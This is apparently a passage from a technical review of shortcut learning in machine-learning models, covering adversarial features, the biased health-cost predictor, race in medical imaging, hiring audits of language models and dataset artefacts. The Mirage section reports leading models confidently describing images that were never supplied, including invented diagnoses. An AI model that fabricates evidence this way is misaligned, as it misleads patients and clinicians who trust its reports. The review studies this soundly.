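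Researchers also disagree about whether better training can close the gap. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that purely feed-forward convolutional networks, in which signals travel only from input to output, will remain biased towards texture whatever their training data. Kayyam attributes much of the conflict in the literature to differences in method and calls for architectures that combine information across the whole picture.

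Retraining ResNet-50 had large effects without any change to its architecture, which counts against the strongest version of this claim. *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* (John, 2025) describes an experiment that also counts against it, in which feed-forward networks learned to link separate edges into outlines. The experiment shows that networks can learn this with suitable training, but training them to label photographs may do little to encourage it. All of the many designs in the New York study had trouble with silhouettes, so the difficulty is not confined to convolutional networks.

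### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

Networks give more weight than people do to visible textures such as an elephant's skin, and they also respond to patterns that people don't notice at all. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered in a way that makes a network misclassify it, though the change is so slight that the picture looks the same to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that the alterations often change patterns that do predict the label. Many researchers had regarded the errors as flaws in the network or accidents of limited training data.

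A pattern can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and each of 1,000 pixels is on average 0.01 brighter than normal in cat pictures and 0.01 darker in dog pictures. Each pixel also varies randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single pixel identifies the animal correctly only 54% of the time, but the sum of all 1,000 is right 99.9% of the time. Darkening every pixel in a cat picture by 0.02, a fifth of the standard deviation, makes the sum almost always indicate a dog.

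Ilyas and colleagues define a feature f as a function that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, the feature is useful if the average of

y × f(x)

is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to each picture. In the cat and dog example, the average is about 0.95 on unaltered pictures and −0.95 after the adversary's changes, so the summed brightness is useful but non-robust.

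To find out whether real photographs contain such features, the researchers did the following:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and choose a different class as the target, say "cat".
3. Hold the network's weights fixed and use gradient descent to adjust the pixels until the network classifies the picture as a cat, while keeping the total change below a small limit.
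4. Label the altered picture "cat", although people still see a dog.
5. Repeat this for the whole training set, and train a new network only on the altered pictures and their new labels.
6. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

They chose the targets in two ways. In one version, each picture's target was random, so the visible content was almost useless for predicting the label. In the other, a fixed rule assigned the same target to every picture of a class, such as "cat" for every dog. Visible content then predicted the new labels perfectly, but a network that relied on it would be wrong on nearly every normal photograph.

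The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and a restricted version of ImageNet. The accuracies below are for unaltered test photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, targets by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

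The new networks scored far above the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10, although almost every training label looked wrong to a person. The patterns they learned from the alterations must also occur in ordinary photographs and indicate the correct class there, or they could not have helped on the test. The fixed-rule result is particularly striking because a network that relied on the visible content would have learned the wrong answers.

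This may also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both can learn the same non-robust features from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule pictures. The better an architecture learned from them, the more often the first network's adversarial examples fooled an ordinary network of that architecture.

### Objections to the experiment

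The online journal *Distill* published a discussion of these results in 2019, and Ilyas and colleagues summarise several of the replies. In one reply, Gabriel Goh pointed out that the alterations might also slightly strengthen visible features of the target class. He found that a network could gain a little test accuracy from this leak in the random-target version. The leak is much less of a problem in the fixed-rule version, where the visible features mostly point to the wrong class.

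Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and showed that a new network trained on them can't learn to classify normal photographs. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit faults in a particular network rather than patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that useful non-robust features exist and that networks will use them unless training discourages it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of adversarial example by calling the faults "adversarial bugs".

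Goh also noted that the formal definition of a "useful but non-robust" feature is too loose, because it would include a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one. Ilyas and colleagues agree, but reply that networks trained on the altered pictures could not have generalised if they had learned only such mixtures.

People may be able to work out some of the supposedly invisible patterns a network responds to, even if they would not use them to name the object themselves. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, discusses experiments in which people tried to guess which label a computer had given to an adversarial image. For most of the images, they guessed correctly at rates well above chance.

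### Whether a network should see as people do

The hospital token in the pneumonia study stopped being useful at a new hospital, but the patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment predict the right class on new, unaltered photographs. These patterns would count as core features under Barsbey and colleagues' formal definition, since their distribution for a given label is the same in training and testing. On this evidence, one can object to them only because people don't use them or because a small deliberate change can reverse them.

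However, the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs. Some of the patterns could be traces of particular cameras or of image compression, and these might not predict the label in pictures from another source. The experiment rules out chance correlations in the training set, but it can't distinguish a subtle property of cats from a consistent side effect of how people collected the cat pictures.

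If the patterns do hold more widely, there is a good case for letting networks use them. Ilyas and colleagues observe that, for a network that only has to predict labels, ears and a tail are no more natural than any other equally predictive feature. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* notes that removing non-robust features made networks less vulnerable but also less accurate on natural images. Bell and Wang's doubts about human-likeness as a standard apply here too, particularly when a network is meant to detect patterns that people miss.

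The best cue also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that computer-vision models relied most on shape and medical-imaging models most on colour, while models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture than the others did. They cite a warning that making medical models rely more on shape could be counterproductive. Pathologists, for example, have good reason to look at the texture of tissue.

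The case for human-like vision is strongest where conditions vary or somebody may tamper with the input. When fog or dusk hides details, people can still recognize objects by their outlines, and the dpa-AFX report lists self-driving cars and visual prostheses as applications where this matters. An attacker can also exploit a non-robust feature, however well it predicts labels on ordinary photographs. In both cases, though, the network needs to work under those conditions, and developers can test this directly. Making its vision more human-like might help, but doesn't guarantee that it will work and isn't the only way to achieve this.

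Whether a network uses the same features as people matters more directly when a person has to check its reasons. Ilyas and colleagues argue that, as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of its decisions can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. Editing a heat map to highlight only ears and tails would hide part of what the network used. They think developers who want explanations people can follow need to train the network to rely on features people can recognise.

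## A health-cost predictor and other accurate but objectionable correlations

A model can use information that people understand, predict its target accurately, and still lead to bad decisions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a commercial model that did this across the United States. Health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, models of this kind rank about 200 million Americans a year. Companies rarely let outsiders examine such models, but the researchers had the model's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records.

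### Equal scores, unequal health

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The model used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. For the programme, the hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

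At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. These severity comparisons used laboratory results and vital signs, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses probably don't explain the gap.

The developer had trained the model to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and health systems treated that prediction as a measure of need. As a prediction of cost, it was about equally good for both groups. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. Researchers call a score calibrated across groups when

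average outcome given the score, for Black patients = average outcome given the score, for White patients.

This was roughly true when the outcome was cost, but not when it was health. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers suggest other reasons, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Their data don't show how much each contributed.

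A perfect prediction of cost can be a poor measure of need. Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A, but only $1,500 on patients in group B. The model predicts every cost exactly, and the programme has three places.

| Patient | Group | Chronic conditions | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Place if ranked by cost | Place if ranked by conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
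| 1 | A | 5 | $10,000 | $10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | B | 6 | $9,000 | $9,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | A | 4 | $8,000 | $8,000 | Yes | No |
| 4 | B | 5 | $7,500 | $7,500 | No | Yes |
| 5 | A | 3 | $6,000 | $6,000 | No | No |
| 6 | B | 4 | $6,000 | $6,000 | No | No |

Patient 3 gets a place ahead of patient 4, who is sicker. Patients 5 and 6 have the same score and cost, but patient 6 has one more condition, which is the pattern Obermeyer and colleagues found at the hospital.

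### Changing the target

The researchers then trained three models of their own in the same way, each to predict a different target. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of the group who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
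| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions therefore nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The paper's better-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The simulation used patients' actual health, which no model could know in advance, so 26.7% is a more realistic guide to what retraining might achieve.

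Doctors made the final enrollment decision for many patients but corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer, the developer repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then kept the inputs and training process but changed the target to a combination of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They measured this reduction in a test on data, not in patients' care, and were still working on a version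 for general use when the paper appeared.

### A wrong target, a stand-in for race, and a true association

Such problems, which people often call "bias", can have different causes and need different remedies. In this case the developer had chosen the wrong target, cost rather than need. Removing race from the inputs had not prevented the problem, and removing more inputs would still have left a model that predicted cost.

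A model with the right target can still rely on a feature that stands in for a protected trait, such as race or sex. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) notes that a person's address often makes it easy to predict their race. Deleting the race column doesn't prevent a model from using race if the address remains.

Even when an association is true, lasting and correctly measured, people may think it should not decide individual cases. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, point out that men are significantly more likely than women to commit acts of violence. A parole model that gave men higher risk scores might therefore predict violence better. Many people would still object to keeping a man in prison because of what other men have done, which makes the correlation normatively spurious.

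### Recognising race from medical scans

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to do it, using patients' self-reported race. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the networks recognised Black patients with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99. When the researchers trained a network on one collection and tested it on another, the AUC was still 0.96 to 0.98, so the networks did not depend on one hospital's markers or machines.

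The researchers looked for simpler explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Networks could still recognise race after the researchers filtered the images so heavily that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays, and one ninth of an image was usually enough. But training on data in which diseases were equally common across races lowered the AUC to 0.75, so disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest.

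*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a different result for ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex well at other institutions, but not race, and what they did learn about race seemed to come from known confounders. Whether a network can recognise race may therefore depend on the type of scan.

Recognising race is also not the same as using it to diagnose disease. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied this by training 3,456 disease detectors on chest X-rays from Boston. For each detector they measured two things:

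- how well a probe could read patients' race, sex or age from the network's internal activity; and
- the fairness gap, meaning the difference between groups in the rate at which the network missed disease.

Detectors that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps. The correlation between the two was 0.71 for race when detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.82 for age when detecting that nothing was wrong. This doesn't prove that the demographic information caused the gaps, since some training settings might increase both. But methods that correct demographic shortcuts, including group DRO and adversarial training, reduced the gaps in the Boston data while keeping similar AUCs.

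The corrections were less dependable at new hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the detectors on X-rays from five other collections, for 16 combinations of disease and demographic attribute. Detectors with high AUCs in Boston usually had high AUCs elsewhere. But in five of the 16 combinations, detectors with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere had only a weak positive correlation. For example, a detector trained at Stanford had almost no gap between men and women there, but in Boston its rate of wrongly declaring sick patients healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

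A developer who can't test at the new hospital would do better to choose the detector that encodes the least demographic information than the one with the smallest local gap, because this led to smaller gaps elsewhere on average. Adversarial training, which removes demographic information from the network's internal activity, also did best among the correction methods.

Yang and colleagues reduced how much information about race the network encoded, which is possible even when the images still contain that information. Their result therefore need not conflict with that of Gichoya and colleagues, who tried to remove race from the images themselves and concluded that making models "colorblind" could be impossible in medical imaging.

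More capable models have not solved the problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compares a leading chest X-ray model with board-certified radiologists and finds consistently larger gaps between demographic groups in the model's diagnoses.

### Names and dialects in hiring

When a model reads a medical scan, the patient's race may be connected to the disease or to access to care, so it is hard to say how much the model should rely on race. Invented job applications avoid this difficulty because researchers can change an applicant's apparent race and nothing else.

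Gao, Jiang and Yan tested 14 language models this way in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). They created 24,024 pairs of applicants for real American job advertisements. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers asked each model whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview.

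Only pairs in which the two applicants got different answers reveal an effect of the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The gap was therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points.

A similar experiment with human employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured White names. After correction for the number of tests, seven favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training after 2023 reversed the bias, but their only evidence from before 2024 comes from one model. They object to a gap in either direction because the applicants differed only in name.

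Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In rankings, applicants listed first gained about 0.11 places, an effect comparable to or larger than any demographic effect they measured. Their tests could rule out fairly small penalties in hiring, but not in the rankings for lending or triage.

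They also warn that names are a weak signal of race, and that results might differ for other signals, such as dialect. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* that language models made fairly positive statements about African Americans when the text mentioned race, but negative judgements when only the dialect implied it. A model that ignores names could therefore still penalise applicants for how they write. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that six models scored non-White candidates lower when job advertisements contained coded exclusionary language.

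### Accuracy and conflicting definitions of fairness

Removing an objectionable correlation can make predictions worse, but sometimes only for a target that nobody should have chosen. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse than the cost model at finding expensive patients, but better at finding sick ones. In other cases the loss is real. Yang and colleagues found that fairer detectors did worse on some other clinically relevant measures, even when their AUCs were similar. They also cite evidence of "leveling down", in which a method makes groups more equal by making predictions worse for everyone.

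Some differences between groups are also medically relevant. Sex affects the risk of breast cancer, for example, so Yang and colleagues argue that a model should rely on it as much as its true effect warrants. Race is a harder case because it may affect disease indirectly, through factors such as income, and these links can vary between places and over time. Using race might improve predictions where a hospital has no record of those factors, but it would also treat patients according to their group's average circumstances. Yang and colleagues leave this choice to the people who deploy the model.

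People who agree that a model should be fair may still want incompatible things. One common definition, equalised odds, requires the same error rates in every group. Another requires that patients who test positive have the same probability of disease in every group. Suppose there are two groups of 100 patients, and half of the first group and a fifth of the second have a disease. In both groups, a network flags 80% of the sick patients and 20% of the healthy ones, so it satisfies equalised odds. In the first group it flags 40 sick and 10 healthy patients, so a flagged patient has an 80% chance of being sick. In the second it flags 16 of each, so the chance is 50%. A stricter threshold for the second group could equalise these chances, but the network would then miss more of that group's sick patients.

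In general, an imperfect model can't satisfy both definitions when the disease is more common in one group. Yang and colleagues saw the same trade-off among their networks that classified X-rays as normal or not. Networks with more equal error rates across age groups tended to have less equal calibration.

### What more data cannot decide

In the example with six patients, the cost predictions are already perfect, so a million more insurance claims would not change who gets a place. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the problem by using patients' health records instead of claims. The records showed that the score was a poor measure of health, but they could not show what the programme ought to measure. Two health systems could accept all the paper's numbers and still choose different targets. One that wanted to help the sickest patients would have reason to change the target, while one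 that mainly wanted to reduce spending might keep it.

The same is true of the parole model. With more records, researchers could measure how much better it predicts violence when it uses a prisoner's sex as an input, but they couldn't determine from the records how large an improvement would justify keeping a man in prison longer because he is a man.

Some researchers have tried to make such judgements more precise with causal models. Under a definition called counterfactual fairness, a decision about someone is fair if it would have been the same had their protected trait been different. Kusner and Loftus give the example of a work visa, where the country an applicant comes from may influence both the applicant's religion and the decision. To test whether the decision is fair to people of different religions, one has to know whether religion affects it directly or only appears to because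 of the country. They point out that both possibilities can produce identical data, so a larger sample would not distinguish them, though experiments and expert knowledge might. Even if only the country affected the decision, people could still disagree about whether it should.

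## Language and image-question models that answer without the evidence

The hiring studies changed an applicant's name and kept the rest of the application the same. A simpler test is to remove the part of the input that should determine the answer. If a model still scores well above chance, either the remaining input contains clues to the answer or the model has seen the questions before.

### Sentence pairs with one sentence missing

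In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Suppose the first sentence is "Two dogs are running through a field." Then "There are animals outdoors" follows, "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts it, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral. Nobody should be able to tell how the two sentences are related from the second one alone.

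This example comes from the instructions for SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs. Crowd workers read photo captions and wrote one sentence of each kind for every caption. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the sentences the workers wrote, using single words and pairs of neighbouring words as features. It got 67.0% of the labels right, while always choosing the most common label would get 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text, it got 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

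The clues, known as annotation artefacts, came from the workers' habits. To contradict a caption, they often used words such as "nobody" and "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping. To write a sentence that followed from the caption, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "at least". They often made neutral sentences longer by adding a reason or a detail, and half of the sentences with 12 or more words were neutral. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their example turns dogs in a field into "animals outdoors".

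Gururangan and colleagues measured how strongly each word indicates a label by its pointwise mutual information,

log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))],

which is zero if the word and the label are unrelated. If a third of all sentences were contradictions, but 90% of those containing "nobody" were, the value would be log 2.7, or about 1. Even the most telling words were fairly rare, so the classifier's score came from many small clues.

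The researchers then labeled the test pairs "easy" if this classifier got them right and "hard" if it got them wrong. The best of three leading models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. The gap supports this, but a model that used only the same clues would score close to zero on the hard pairs, where the clues point to the wrong label. The score of 72.7% therefore suggests that the model also used the first sentence.

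Deleting the easy pairs would not fix the dataset. If developers removed every contradiction that contains "no", the word would appear only in the other two classes and become a clue to those instead. The researchers suggest balancing such words across the classes.

The models in that study are now obsolete, but the problem with the data remains. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) finds that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are the strongest signs of contradiction in SNLI. Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't help much. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can also predict the labels from the second sentence alone when a language model wrote it. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences did much better on other language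 models' sentences than on SNLI, so language models may share some of the patterns that reveal the label.

### Sentences that reuse the same words

A model can also label many sentence pairs correctly by comparing their words, without using their meaning. In SNLI, 8.8% of the sentences that follow from the caption use only words from the caption, compared with 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, a sentence made entirely of the caption's words follows from it about 96% of the time.

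McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published a test set called HANS in 2019 to catch models that rely on this kind of overlap. In each pair of sentences, the second reuses words from the first, but it follows from the first in only half the pairs. For example, "The judge praised the lawyer" doesn't follow from "The lawyer praised the judge", although both use the same words. Word overlap and meaning usually suggest the same answer, but in this pair they suggest different ones, as shape and texture do for the cat with elephant skin.

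In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report HANS scores for two language models after training on MultiNLI. BERT scored about 52%, barely better than guessing, although it gets more than 80% of ordinary MultiNLI pairs right. RoBERTa, a similar model whose general training was longer and used more text, scored 74.5%. Better general training therefore seems to reduce reliance on overlap without any special remedy. But BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, so their scores are weak evidence about current language models.

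### Diagnoses from images that nobody supplied

Researchers found similar clues in early datasets of questions about images. More recent models can answer such questions in great detail, and some can do so without the image.

For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that only make sense with an image, in 20 categories ranging from X-rays to number plates. They sent the questions without images to leading models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models answered more than 60% of the questions without mentioning the missing image or expressing doubt. For most models, the rate rose to 90% or more when the researchers added a common instruction to base answers on the visual evidence.

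When asked what tissue a slide showed, with no slide attached, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each cited details of the missing slide. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis, again without an image, 200 times in each of five fields: skin moles, heart traces, brain scans, chest X-rays and pathology slides. It sometimes called the result normal or gave no diagnosis, but overall it more often named a disease, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt in this experiment included a false statement that one file was attached, which probably made the invented diagnoses more likely. A real system might send the same message if an upload failed.

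The researchers then removed the images from six established benchmarks. They report that four models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. For three of the benchmarks, they also give the number of questions that three models answered correctly without images. Each cell below shows a model's accuracy without images, calculated from those counts, followed by its accuracy with images.

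| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8%, 61.5% | 44.9%, 63.5% | 32.1%, 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9%, 65.5% | 49.2%, 65.9% | 37.9%, 77.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9%, 76.0% | 49.6%, 68.0% | 44.6%, 81.0% |

Random guessing would score 20% on the two medical benchmarks, which offer five options per question, so the models clearly used information in the text. The MMMU-Pro results are notable because that benchmark was designed to exclude questions that text-only models could solve.

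Asadi and colleagues also claim that a model's accuracy without images always exceeded the extra accuracy it gained from them. By their own counts, this is false for Gemini 3 Pro on both medical benchmarks. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained another 36.7 points with them. The share of accuracy that a model keeps without images also exaggerates the problem when guessing is easy. One of the other benchmarks has only yes-or-no questions, so tossing a coin would score about 50%, which is 62.5% of the accuracy of a model that scored 80% with the images.

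The strongest evidence that questions contain clues comes from a text-only model. The researchers trained a small language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions it beat all the leading image models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Like the SNLI classifier, it had learned patterns in its own benchmark. The radiologists had not practised on thousands of the benchmark's questions, so the comparison is very weak evidence of who reads X-rays better.

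Some of the accuracy may come from memory, because the benchmark questions are public and the models may have seen them in training. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images. GPT-5.1 did worse when told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Benchmark designers often use such a prompt to find questions that don't need the image, so they may miss some. It is unclear why the wording matters. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the models work differently when they behave as though an image exists, but did not examine the models' internal activity.

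They propose a remedy called B-Clean. Each model first answers the whole benchmark without images, and the researchers delete every question that any model gets right. They then compare the models on the remaining questions, this time with the images. B-Clean removed about three quarters of the questions in each of the three benchmarks in the table, and changed the ranking of the models on two of them.

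However, B-Clean also deletes questions that a model got right by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so cleaning would remove about half of a benchmark that contained no clues. Cleaning also keeps the questions whose text misled every model, and these may be unusually hard. On MicroVQA, the models scored only 15% to 23% after cleaning, and Asadi and colleagues warn against treating these scores as absolute measures of visual ability.

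They also recommend private or regularly updated benchmarks, and routine tests with each kind of input removed. A deployed system could compare its answers with and without the image before it responds. In a companion study of models that read heart scans, a system with this kind of check stopped describing missing images without losing diagnostic accuracy.

### Predicting people's choices without the task

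What counts as necessary evidence is less obvious when a model predicts what somebody will do next. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model of the same name on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. The text for each experiment gives the instructions, then what a participant saw, chose and won. In one experiment, participants decide which trees to plant in two gardens and learn from their points which kinds grow well. Centaur usually predicted choices better than models that psychologists had designed for those tasks.

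Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered its input for four tasks on which it had done especially well. They tried three versions:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what each participant saw, chose and won.
- They removed everything except the choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time.

Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it was given only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical patterns and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

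Past choices can be very informative. The researchers scored each prediction by −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the participant's actual choice, so lower is better. Suppose a person choosing between two buttons repeats their last choice 80% of the time. A model that knows only this has an average score of

−(0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2) = 0.50,

compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. A psychological model that predicts choices from rewards but ignores repetition could easily do worse.

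But repetition is also a real part of human behaviour, so a model of people should take it into account, whereas the word "nobody" in SNLI is irrelevant to whether a sentence follows. The instruction to output J is also a questionable test. Centaur's task is to predict what participants will do, and the record after the instruction showed them pressing other keys, so a good predictor would have reason to disregard the instruction.

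Centaur did use the rest of the text to some extent, because it was significantly more accurate with the original input than with any of the altered versions. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found a similar mixture. Centaur beat specialised models without any description of the task, but did worse than them on other tasks when the researchers removed the past choices. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) proposes to separate these influences by writing the prediction as

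P(next choice | instructions, stimuli, feedback, past choices)

and altering the parts independently across 32 tasks.

Centaur has also been tested on a task it was not trained on, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to work out a sorting rule that changes without warning. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that a specialised model predicted people's choices on this test better than Centaur did. When Centaur did the test itself, it kept following old rules much more often than people do.

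Binz and colleagues had not responded to questions when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* The article notes that Liu and Ding do not address Centaur's success with participants absent from its training data. That success doesn't settle whether their critique is right, because new participants in the same experiments probably repeat their choices in similar ways. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that the critique covers only four tasks and doesn't refute the wider project, but does shift the burden of proof.

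### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

Researchers can also replace the evidence with nonsense instead of deleting it. In an example from *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025), a language model still answers "France" when "Where is Paris located?" becomes "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The two questions share a pattern of parts of speech, which Shaib and colleagues call a syntactic template.

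To study this under controlled conditions, they took facts from Wikipedia and gave each type of fact its own template. Sentences linking a place to its country, for example, had the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y." They kept the wording vague so that it would not reveal the subject. They trained three sizes of the OLMo 2 model on 21,606 examples, then tested them with altered sentences. The table gives the largest model's accuracy when the template matched the type of fact and when it came from another type.

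| Version of the sentence | Usual template | Another subject's template |
|---|---|---|
| Exact training wording | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Opposite meaning | 93% | 56% |
| Random words in the same pattern | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different pattern | 84% | 50% |

Reversing the meaning made almost no difference within the usual template, but changing the template cut accuracy by more than half. Nonsense usually stopped the model from giving the expected answer, so the question about Paris being "clouded" is not typical of this experiment.

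The design may have forced the model to rely on templates. If a sentence only states that two things are associated, its template is one of the few clues to which kind of association the researchers mean. Someone who completes it with a different fact about Paris hasn't necessarily misunderstood it. The experiment shows that a model can learn to connect a pattern with a subject, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

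Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on tasks from a public collection of training prompts. When they replaced words with synonyms in a tweet-sentiment task, GPT-4o scored 69% with prompts they classed as familiar and 36% with the others. They classed a prompt as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording. A model that gets a prompt wrong will often still get it wrong after a few words change, so some of this gap would appear even without any link between pattern and subject. The researchers note that they could not confirm whether GPT-4o had trained on these prompts, and they did not test reasoning models.

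### Changing the evidence instead of removing it

A model's success without the evidence shows that the evidence isn't needed to score well on the benchmark, not that the model ignores it when it is available. In the SNLI experiment, the classifier that received one sentence was a different model from the ones that received both. Asadi and colleagues tested the same models with and without images, and they say they aren't claiming that models never use images. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA more than doubled when it received the images, so it must have used them for many of the questions.

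A more direct test is a counterfactual edit, which changes only one part of the input. Suppose a model reads "A man is eating a sandwich" and "The man is not eating", and answers "contradiction". If we change the first sentence to "A man is asleep on a bench", the second now follows from it, so a model that compares the sentences should change its answer. A model that relies on the word "not" will still answer "contradiction".

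Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested RoBERTa on sentence pairs that a classifier could label from one sentence alone. They edited the other sentence to change the right answer, and found that RoBERTa could follow the change despite strong clues to the old label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and datasets, and found that some models trained on complete inputs still relied on one part, depending on the task and the data.

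The opposite edit removes a suspected clue and keeps the right answer the same. Ravuru and Srivastava automate this in UNMASK:

1. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that can check whether any sentence pair has it.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go with a particular label in two separate parts of the training data.
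3. A check on the trained classifier drops patterns that don't seem to mislead it on real examples.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove each remaining pattern without changing the right label. The program confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
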